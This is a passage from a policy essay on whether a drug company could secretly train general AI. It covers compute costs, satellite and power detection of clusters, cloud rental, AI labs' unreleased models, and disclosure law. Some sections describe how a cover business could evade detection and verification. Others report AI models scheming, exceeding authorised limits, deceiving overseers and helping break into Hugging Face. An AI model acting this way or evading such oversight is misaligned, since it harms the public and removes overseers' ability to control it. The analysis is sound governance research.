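These results are rough but not far off. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. On 100,000 chips, that would take 102 days rather than 145, apparently because xAI got more out of each chip than the 40 percent assumed here. The electricity averages 1.26 kilowatts per chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per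 chip, which is close to both Epoch AI's figure and the one used here.

LillyPod would take 17 years to train Grok 4. Roche's chips would take five, and probably longer in practice, because they are spread across several sites on two continents. However, LillyPod could do the computation for training DeepSeek-V3 in about six weeks. So a drug company already openly owns enough computing power to train one of the best models of 2024, but not nearly enough to train one of the best models of 2025 before that model is badly out of date.

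The gap is probably wider for models released in 2026, but their developers have disclosed little about training compute. Grok 4 is the largest known training run, and later ones may well have been larger. Epoch AI finds that training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a typical frontier run in the middle of 2026 took about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take 100,000 H100s two years. At that rate, frontier training compute grows nineteenfold in 22 months, slightly more than the sixteenfold growth in the drug industry's largest cluster.

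Very large training runs are becoming common, though. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a threshold used in some laws. If Epoch AI's trend continues, there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Roche's chips could do a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about a year. Epoch AI counts only models that their developers have announced, so its list would not include a secret one.

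The reasoning above uses Grok 4 as a stand-in for a general AI, which it wasn't. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a general AI. It might take a hundred times as much as Grok 4 did, or almost none if Steven Byrnes is right about the brain.

### Cheaper training, failed experiments and everyday use

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The next table applies this estimate to a company that wants to match Grok 4 in mid-2027, two years after that model's release.

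| Computing needed halves every | FLOP needed in mid-2027 | Time on LillyPod | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 7 to 8 months | 52 days |
| 8 months | 6 × 10²⁵ | 2 years | 6 months |
| 14 months | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 5 years | 15 months |

In the middle row, 10,000 chips do in six months the work that would have taken them four years with 2025 methods. This is the best reason to think that a cluster of ordinary size for a drug company might one day be enough to build general AI. But competitors with far more chips can use the same published methods, so to get ahead with 10,000 chips, the company would need methods that nobody else has.

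The company could look for new methods without much hardware. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came out of work on fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no technique that could reliably find all clusters of that size in the world. But he reports that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and that several of the most important methods help more at some scales than at others. The company would eventually have to test its discovery on a big cluster.

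The final run is also only part of the work, as it was for DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI compares companies' total spending on research computing with the cost of their final runs because the two can differ so much. If the final run takes a quarter of the computing, which is only a guess, all the times in both tables quadruple unless the company buys four times as many chips.

After training, the company has to run the AI, which by a common rule of thumb takes two operations per active parameter for each token. If the AI uses 100 billion parameters per token and thinks for a million tokens about each problem, roughly the length of ten novels, each problem takes 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. Chips usually reach a smaller share of their theoretical speed when running an AI than when training it, so assume that an H100 manages 10 percent. It would then finish a problem in 2,000 seconds, and 1,000 H100s could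 finish about 43,000 problems a day. Drug discovery might not need nearly that much capacity, but thousands of AI researchers working around the clock could easily use all of it.

Using the AI is much easier to fit into a drug company than training it. According to R&D World, Lilly already runs Nemotron 3 Ultra, a language model with about 550 billion parameters that anyone can download, on LillyPod, and staff can use it as much as they like. Lilly also trains its own models on chemistry, biology, clinical and manufacturing data. Lilly's chief AI officer describes this kind of use on LinkedIn, so a visitor who found a huge language model running at a drug company in 2026 could have taken it for ordinary business.

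### Counting chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), by Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, examines how governments could enforce an international agreement to limit AI, if one existed, against countries that might cheat. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the usual kind of AI chip.) This is a harder problem than the drug company poses. Part of the paper's answer is to find every large group of undeclared chips.

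The most direct way to find hidden chips is to follow the sales. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced AI processors, and only three firms make the special memory they need. Analysts can estimate how many chips exist and look for the buyers in company accounts, announcements and power contracts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, which would leave on the order of a million untraced.

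The million missing chips are ten times the number in the largest cluster in the table, so chip counts can't rule out a secret project. But the gap isn't evidence for one either, because it is the difference between two large estimates, and a 5 percent error in the world total would change it by a million chips. A cluster of 100,000 chips is only half a percent of the total, far too small to detect by this kind of counting.

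Knowing who owns a chip is also not enough to know where it is or who uses it. Epoch AI's catalogue of the largest AI data centres covers about 15 percent of the world's chips, though Epoch AI looked only for the biggest and most visible sites. Its estimates of who uses the chips cover only five leading AI developers, and its other work suggests that most AI computing goes to uses other than frontier AI. A drug company would be one of thousands of businesses with such uses.

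Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technical obstacle to governments tracking chip shipments now. They warn that tracking gets harder the longer governments wait, presumably because more chips will have changed hands by then. Chips that securely report their own location would be more useful than shipment tracking, but no working prototypes exist yet.

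### Looking for buildings

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a data centre needs cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. Koopmanschap and Barten consider data centres of four sizes, assuming about one kilowatt of power per H100 chip.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What stands outside | Chance of detection, if nobody is hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | Very good |
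| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers | Good |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units, as on a hospital or hotel | Poor |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning; it all fits in a 12-metre container | Close to none |

A building holding 10,000 chips would look odd because it would have a row of cooling towers despite its small size. The chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower.

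The dividing line at 10 megawatts comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. In his sample, it found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a small number, and such a test can include only data centres that somebody already knew about. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis, that intelligence agencies may be able to do better, and that deliberate hiding needs more study. They think nobody can rule out a secret facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner is trying to hide it, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

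Electricity records give a second, independent sign. Offices and shops use less power at night, whereas a data centre uses nearly the same amount all the time. A power company would certainly notice a steady 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres of at least that size, and Scher and Thiergart give about 500. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily, so the company can't tell from the meter that a customer is doing AI. A customer using one megawatt could be a cold-storage warehouse or a large supermarket.

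A drug company with factories and refrigerated warehouses has ordinary reasons to use electricity all night. An extra megawatt or two for computing would hardly stand out, but 140 megawatts would.

### Informants and intelligence agencies

Satellite images and electricity meters can't show what a company plans to do, so recent papers on verification rely heavily on information from people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six fairly independent ways to check what a country does with its AI chips. Three use technology in or around the chips, and the other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary spying. The paper treats satellite images and public information only as a useful supplement.

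The human methods already exist, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well they work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Grimes's leak rate has the same uncertainty, and a well-chosen group of 50 would be hard to expose.

Scher suggests paying for information. An American programme offers people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests that agencies search financial records for chip rentals and unusual hiring. Perhaps tens of thousands of people in the world can advance frontier AI, so an agency could in principle notice when several of them move to a biotech firm.

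He still expects secret AI research to be harder to find than secret weapons programmes were. Chips and data centres are the only ingredients with much physical presence, and research needs relatively few chips. The Soviet germ-weapons programme had dozens of sites, yet Western agencies couldn't prove their case until people defected.

Everything in these papers also depends on a government looking for hidden AI projects. Most of the methods would need new laws or an international agreement to work fully, and no such agreement exists. Nobody currently inspects drug companies to find out what their chips are computing. An agency that did start searching would probably begin with known AI companies and rival governments, and it might take a long time to get to a drug company.

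### Explaining a cluster that everyone can see

A drug company can disclose its computing cluster in its annual report, whereas a government that wants a secret AI project has to hide the building. Most of the detection methods would do little to expose the company's secret, because they are ways of finding out that a cluster exists. The company only has to give a believable account of what the cluster is for, much as the CIA did with a ship that was too large to hide.

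Suppose that one in every thousand drug companies with a 2,000-chip cluster secretly had a general AI. An analyst who discovered such a cluster at one of them would learn nothing useful, because the other 999 have clusters too, and the chance that this company had a general AI would still be one in a thousand.

The size of the cluster can change this. Suppose the secret company needs 100,000 chips, and only one honest drug company in 200 would ever buy that many. Finding a cluster of that size would raise the chance that its owner is secretly building general AI from 0.1 percent to about 17 percent. That is enough to make a journalist or an intelligence agency curious, but the company would still more likely be honest and very ambitious. In 2026 a cluster of 100,000 chips would be about 13 times as large as everything Roche has announced, and it would become the best-known computer in the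 drug industry.

A supplier's engineers could ask why a drug company wants so many chips wired together as a single machine, when much of its chemistry could run as thousands of separate small jobs. A company that trains large models of biology could plausibly answer that the training requires it, and suppliers have no strong reason to doubt this, since they are paid either way. Suppliers also like to advertise their customers, so refusing all publicity might attract more attention than accepting it.

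Inspectors would have to get close to the chips to learn what they are doing, because the heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the cluster and very little of it shows up on the company's internet connection. Baker and colleagues describe devices that could record the traffic between chips or measure their power use, then check the results against what the owner claims to be running. Much of this technology is unbuilt or untested, and they expect that owners could get around it until researchers make much more progress. The company would also have to let the inspectors in, and no law requires a drug company to do that just because it owns a supercomputer.

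A cover business would therefore hide a cluster of a few thousand chips well, but it would hide one of 100,000 rather poorly. Only the larger cluster could train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

### Renting the computing

The company could rent 100,000 chips instead of building anything. At $2 per chip-hour, the rent DeepSeek assumed for V3, a 145-day run would cost about $700 million. That is more than three years of Insilico's revenue at its 2026 rate, and 9 percent of the money Isomorphic has raised.

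A company that rents chips from a cloud provider doesn't have to hide the building or the electricity, which belong to the provider. Anyone who traces the chips will also be led to the provider. But the provider knows who is paying, how many chips they are using, for how long, and whether those chips are working together on one job, none of which a satellite could detect. Drug companies that own their hardware often involve outsiders too. NVIDIA's *Computational Science Accelerates Research Innovation at Bristol Myers Squibb* mentions that the data-centre company Equinix manages the firm's cluster and another company supplies AI expertise.

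A provider doesn't normally read its customers' data, and a drug company can insist on strict confidentiality to protect patients' records and unpatented molecules. Power use and network traffic can suggest that a customer is training a large model, but the provider can't easily tell from them whether it is a language model or a protein model.

Checking the identity of computing providers' customers wouldn't help much. Two of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require providers to do this. It might stop a criminal using a fake company, but the drug company is real, with a bank account, a laboratory and perhaps a partnership with Eli Lilly.

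The size of the order would be harder to explain. Few customers of any kind rent 100,000 chips at once, and the provider's executives would probably have to approve the order and move other customers to make room. Some of the largest providers, such as Google, also build frontier models, so the company might be asking a competitor for the computers. Executives there would be well placed to guess that a drug company had trained an enormous model, though they couldn't tell from the bill whether it had worked.

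## Unreleased models inside AI companies, and what the law makes them disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic openly train AI on enormous clusters, but outsiders can't see how good their newest models are, because a developer can use a model in its own work before telling anyone about it. This internal deployment is the closest real situation to a drug company secretly building general AI, since the AI company is known but its best system is not public. Even if AI companies reveal their best models quickly, a drug company might not have the same reasons to do so, and then only the law would force it to disclose anything.

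### A gap of three to nine months

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed in an April 2025 AI Futures Project essay comparing secret AGI with the Manhattan Project that a frontier capability typically exists for about three to nine months before the company announces it. He expected the first AGI to stay secret for some months by default, known only to a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff.

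Kokotajlo also predicted that the leaders would try to lengthen the gap because they feared rivals, the public and the government, much as in the essay on secret intelligence explosions. The AI would make secrecy easier by doing much of the research, so fewer people would need to know than in Dragonfly, Google's abandoned plan for a censored Chinese search engine. He allows that he could be wrong if an AGI had to learn from millions of conversations with customers, which a company could hardly hide.

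He expects the leaders to tell the White House, even if their motives are bad. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew about it would see the whistleblower as a traitor. The drug company would be hiding its AI from the government too, so it would not have this protection.

Kokotajlo thinks secrecy is unsafe because a few dozen people would have to work out whether the AI was trustworthy, and an equally small group would decide which warnings to take seriously. He compares this with rocketry, where SpaceX's new rockets still blow up even though the company can simulate a launch using well-understood physics. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals a neural network will end up with. Developers can find and fix many mistakes, but some would produce an AI that tries to stop them from noticing. Once the AI is more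 capable than its makers and has wide access to their systems, one such mistake could be catastrophic.

Even an AI that did exactly what its makers wanted would give them enormous power. They might use it to take over the government, or just to avoid a trial for the risks they had taken.

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness. He thought it would start a race that the least careful company would win, and that the best protection was for good people to build AGI first. He now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, that China's government will find out whatever the public knows, and that even good people would be tempted to abuse their position. He wants companies to keep the weights secret but publish their internal models' test scores, give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use, and let employees publicly criticise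 the company's case that its AI is safe.

One commenter on the AI Futures Project essay doubts that openness would spread power, arguing that power belongs to whoever chooses the AI's goals and that a government that heard about the project could take it over. This is a good objection to Kokotajlo's hopes for democracy, but not to his point about safety. That point applies strongly to the drug company, which would rely on perhaps 50 people, all chosen partly because they would keep the secret, to judge whether the confinement works.

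### Apollo's proposals

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a longer analysis the same month, *AI Behind Closed Doors*. In it, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect developers to keep more models for their own use, because a model that can do AI research may be worth more to its developer than to any customer. If such a model took a company from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, the company could make progress that no sales income would buy.

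The few past cases found roughly fit Kokotajlo's guess. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, which imitates voices, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

Stix and colleagues warn that a company's staff may use a model with weaker safeguards than the version customers get. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which answer every request, including harmful ones. An internal model might also have access to the company's code, its computing cluster and the training of its own successor. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that there was almost no public evidence about what companies did.

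Their main proposal is that a developer should test a model for scheming (secretly pursuing goals that its makers don't share) before the developer's own staff use it. The developer would also limit which employees can use the model and for what. A board would oversee these decisions, perhaps with outside members or as part of a government agency. The developer would tell selected officials what its internal models can do and plan with governments for emergencies. In return, it might get help with electricity and security.

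By 2026 the big developers were doing some of this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the company's first 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before wide internal use. It also describes problems with Anthropic's safety processes that staff found only after they had started using the model. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI temporarily stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that in August the company started monitoring all agentic uses of its next model (those in which the model takes actions).

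A drug company could copy the tests and the access limits without telling anyone, but it could not report to officials and keep its AI secret. Even informing its own staff would be a problem. Stix and colleagues want everyone who uses an internal model to know what it can do, including its dangerous abilities, so the chemists using it would learn the secret.

### Four unreleased models in 2026

Four models from 2026 make it possible to check Kokotajlo's guess, though only two have a reliable starting date.

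| Model | First known date inside the company | When and how outsiders learned of it | Gap | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February: wide internal use | 26 March: leaked draft | 30 days | How long earlier versions had existed |
| GPT-6 Astra | By late July: solving mathematics problems | By 1 August: OpenAI named it | Unknown | When staff began using it |
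| GPT-6.1 Astra | By September: internal tests | 28 September: press report | Unknown | When training ended, and the full test results |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | 28 August: training began | 8 September: OpenAI announced it | 11 days | Its name and the prompts |

The public learned about Anthropic's Mythos model from a leaked draft before Anthropic announced it. Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026) reports that the draft was among nearly 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. According to the draft, Anthropic had finished training the model. Some customers were already trying it and had apparently kept quiet. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed, then published a system card on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. It did not release the model to the public, and gave access only to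 selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

OpenAI revealed GPT-6 Astra before releasing it, by publicising its work on ten old mathematical problems. On 1 August Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the company's description of "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". Six days later OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety policy, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* mentions that staff had been using the model for "weeks" by then but gives no start date.

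Much less is known about GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved a planned October release of the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, had already said that the company restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. It did not say whether that run would produce GPT-6.1.

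The mathematics model became public knowledge fastest. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began training it on 28 August, and on 1 September set it to work on famous unsolved problems after hearing a rumour that someone else had solved two. By 5 September, one group of about 10,000 copies had produced a proof about the equations that describe how fluids move. OpenAI announced the result three days later and described the model as "significantly more capable" than Astra, which it had released five days before the announcement.

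The announcement revealed how capable the model was but gave few other details. In October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts from the model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent panel of mathematicians had asked AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing behind such results. OpenAI published estimates of the computing, but according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* it withheld the prompts and the model's name. It also gave no release date.

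### Why the short gaps are only partly reassuring

The two gaps that can be dated are 11 and 30 days, far shorter than three months. Both might be somewhat longer if measured from when the capability first existed. Early versions of Mythos, for example, must have existed before 24 February. But the mathematics model was still in training when OpenAI announced it, so its gap can't be much longer than the table shows.

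OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in a briefing on Astra's release that he believed the company had reached AGI and that "it might be about this model", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Kokotajlo's definition of AGI is much stricter, so this doesn't refute his prediction. But OpenAI evidently didn't try to hide a model it considered close to AGI.

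Short gaps are also the easiest to observe. Suppose that on the first of every month from January to October, AI companies start using two new models, and reveal one after a month and the other after nine months. The true average gap is five months. By the end of October, outsiders know about nine models with a gap of one month and only one with a gap of nine, so the average they can measure is

(9 × 1 + 1 × 9) / 10 = 1.8 months.

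At least one unreleased OpenAI model might have stayed secret for good if it had not helped break into another company, Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that the model, which OpenAI has never publicly named, played a key role in the attack and that OpenAI has since deactivated it.

So Kokotajlo's guess looks too long for the models that outsiders know about, and nobody can check the rest. AI companies had good reasons to talk about these models. OpenAI wanted credit for its mathematics and had been publishing results from unreleased models since at least February, when its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research problems. Anthropic's draft existed because the company was preparing a product launch. A drug company that wanted to hide its AI would have neither motive. It might still have an accident like the Hugging Face attack, but a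 confined AI with no network connection is less likely to cause one.

### When American state laws apply

Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed AI laws and found that lawmakers had mostly defined "deploy" loosely enough that it could cover a company's own use of a model. Since then, California and New York have passed laws specifically about developers of frontier models. Both mainly use training compute and revenue to decide who must report.

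Suppose the drug company trains its general AI with either 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP (the 90-day run on 10,000 H100s) or 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (about the amount used to train Grok 4).

| Law | Main thresholds | In force | At 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | Not covered | Covered, with few duties unless revenue is above $500 million |
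| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; main duties also need revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2027 | Not covered | Main duties only if revenue is above $500 million |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Possibly covered, with extra duties | Possibly covered, with extra duties |

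California's law requires a developer above both thresholds to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model it uses internally gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal risks, normally every three months, though the public may never see these summaries. It must publish a separate report on each new model only when it makes the model available to others, so a hidden AI would not require one.

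A drug company like Insilico, with revenue equivalent to about $213 million a year, would be exempt from the rules on internal use even if it trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would still have to report certain dangerous incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. But the company would not face the fines of up to $1 million per violation, which apply only to larger developers.

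California's $500 million revenue threshold spares small firms paperwork, but it also exempts companies that have raised billions but have little revenue from most of the state's duties. Safe Superintelligence has raised about $8 billion and sells nothing, so on its own it would fall below the threshold. So would a drug company with billions from investors and no approved drug. But California counts the combined revenue of all companies under common control, so if Alphabet controls Isomorphic, Isomorphic is far above the threshold.

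The compute threshold is also likely to matter less as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, the company could match Grok 4 in mid-2027 with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold in both states. California counts the computing used for later fine-tuning toward the total. Its Department of Technology must also consider each year, starting by January 2027, whether the definitions need changing, so the legislature could lower the threshold, but only after someone had noticed the problem.

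California's law covers "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and design for many different tasks. A system of any size trained only on chemistry arguably doesn't qualify, even if it turned out to be able to reason about anything. But a modern language model certainly would qualify, even if its owners used it only for chemistry.

New York's lawmakers amended the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. Large developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours and file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law covers models that a company develops or operates at least partly in New York, so it might not apply to a drug company whose laboratories and computers are elsewhere.

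It is less clear how Illinois' SB 315 would treat the company. If its thresholds match California's, the answers at both sizes are the same as under California's law. Requiring independent audits would be an important addition, because neither California nor New York requires them and an auditor could ask for training records. But a company that didn't admit to having a frontier model would not hire an auditor.

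### Whether the European Union would cover it

The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's, so both training runs exceed it. It has no minimum revenue. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this level poses systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole European market or public safety. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model.

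However, these duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market. The Act's preamble says they shouldn't apply to a company's own model when it is used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. It is hard to tell whether the Act covers the hidden AI. An AI that designs every molecule the company licenses looks essential to its product, but the company's lawyers would argue that it sells molecules, not AI, and that the Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

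The second argument would be weaker if the AI also planned the company's finances or wrote its regulatory filings. An American firm with no European business would have a stronger case than one that licensed its drugs to a partner in Paris. The Commission could fine a company that broke these rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a firm of Insilico's size, 3 percent is about $6 million, so the maximum fine would be €15 million.

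### Whether anyone would notice a missing report

Regulators depend on developers to count their own training compute and report when they cross a threshold. None of these laws requires a cloud provider to report a customer that has crossed one. A regulator that already suspected the drug company could ask it for information, and in Europe could legally require it to respond. But a cluster of ordinary size would not give the regulator a reason to suspect the company.

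California's fine is also a weak deterrent, because the maximum for one violation is about 0.2 percent of what Grok 4 cost to train. The owners would probably worry more about what would follow if a regulator found the AI, such as publicity or a lawsuit from investors.

An employee is again the most likely source, and the law protects some employees better than others. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees who warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law, but it protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. A chemist who worked out the secret would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a legal violation. New York has a similar general law, and since August 2026 the EU's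 whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act.

All this helps an employee much less if the company has done nothing illegal. An American drug company that trained a general AI with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and didn't lie to investors, could probably keep it secret without breaking any AI law. An employee who revealed it might be disclosing a trade secret. American federal law allows people to give trade secrets to officials or lawyers in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of the law. It doesn't protect a researcher who goes to a newspaper because she thinks the public should know.

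### What the company would have to tell investors

The company would have more trouble with securities law, which has no compute threshold. In the United States, even a private company commits fraud if it sells shares using a statement that is materially false or that misleads by omitting something important. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused the private blood-testing company Theranos of raising more than $700 million through false claims about its technology. In 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

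Hiding technology from investors can be fraud, just as it was for Theranos to claim technology it didn't have. If the drug company told investors that their money would pay for cancer trials and then spent half a billion dollars training a general AI, they would have a strong complaint, however well the AI worked. People who sold their shares too cheaply because they didn't know about the AI could complain too. The company would be safer if it took money only from a few investors and told them the truth, but then they would all know the secret.

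A listed company has to report regularly on its business, finances and main risks. A general AI would surely be important enough to include, since it might be worth more than the rest of the company. But in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over an omission unless it makes some other statement misleading. The SEC can still act against a company that leaves required information out of its reports.

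The company could legally refuse to discuss its AI but could not lie about it. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a firm that had denied being in merger talks, the Supreme Court accepted that "no comment" is generally equivalent to silence. A drug company could probably give the same answer about its models, much as the CIA did about the Glomar Explorer. But a chief executive who told analysts that the company's models could only do chemistry would be making a false statement. Executives also couldn't legally buy the company's shares before revealing the AI.

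Insilico's shares trade in Hong Kong, where a listed company must normally disclose price-sensitive information as soon as it reasonably can. Trade secrets are exempt as long as the company keeps them confidential, so a company might not have to disclose a hidden AI until there was a serious leak.

The company's financial auditors would see the computing bills, and it is a crime to mislead the auditors of an American listed company. They would check that the chips existed and the invoices were real, but would have no reason to ask what the chips were calculating. A suspicious employee could take the same invoices to the SEC, which accepts anonymous tips through a lawyer and can pay for successful ones, so a complaint about misspent money might have a better chance than a warning about AI.

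### What drug regulators ask

Drug regulators would learn little about a company's AI. Before the first human trial in the United States, a company has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the molecule's structure, the way it makes the drug, the results of laboratory and animal tests, and a plan for the trial. It doesn't have to explain how it came up with the molecule. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI excludes drug discovery. In a 2024 paper, the European Medicines Agency considered AI in discovery low-risk from a regulator's point of view, because the company bears most of the loss if the AI works badly.

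When a company uses AI to help produce evidence for the FDA, such as by choosing doses, selecting patients or analysing results, the agency's draft guidance asks the company to explain what the model does and why its answers are reliable enough for that purpose. So the company could use its general AI to rank molecules without telling anyone, but it would face questions if it used the AI in clinical trials. It could avoid most of those questions by having the general AI build a narrow model and submitting only that. Inspectors check trial records and factories, and have no routine reason to examine a research cluster.

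Stix and colleagues cite the drug industry as an example of governments checking dangerous research before anything goes on sale. The drug company would need permission to test a new pill on even one volunteer, but it could run the AI that designed the pill without permission.

Patents might cause the company more trouble than the regulators. American law accepts only humans as inventors, so the company would have to name a chemist who had conceived the molecule. If the AI had done all the inventing, the patent could be invalid. The patent office would probably accept the company's statement of who the inventor was, but makers of generic drugs often challenge the patents on successful medicines. They would have a financial reason to investigate thoroughly, and their lawyers could demand the company's research records and question the chemist under oath.
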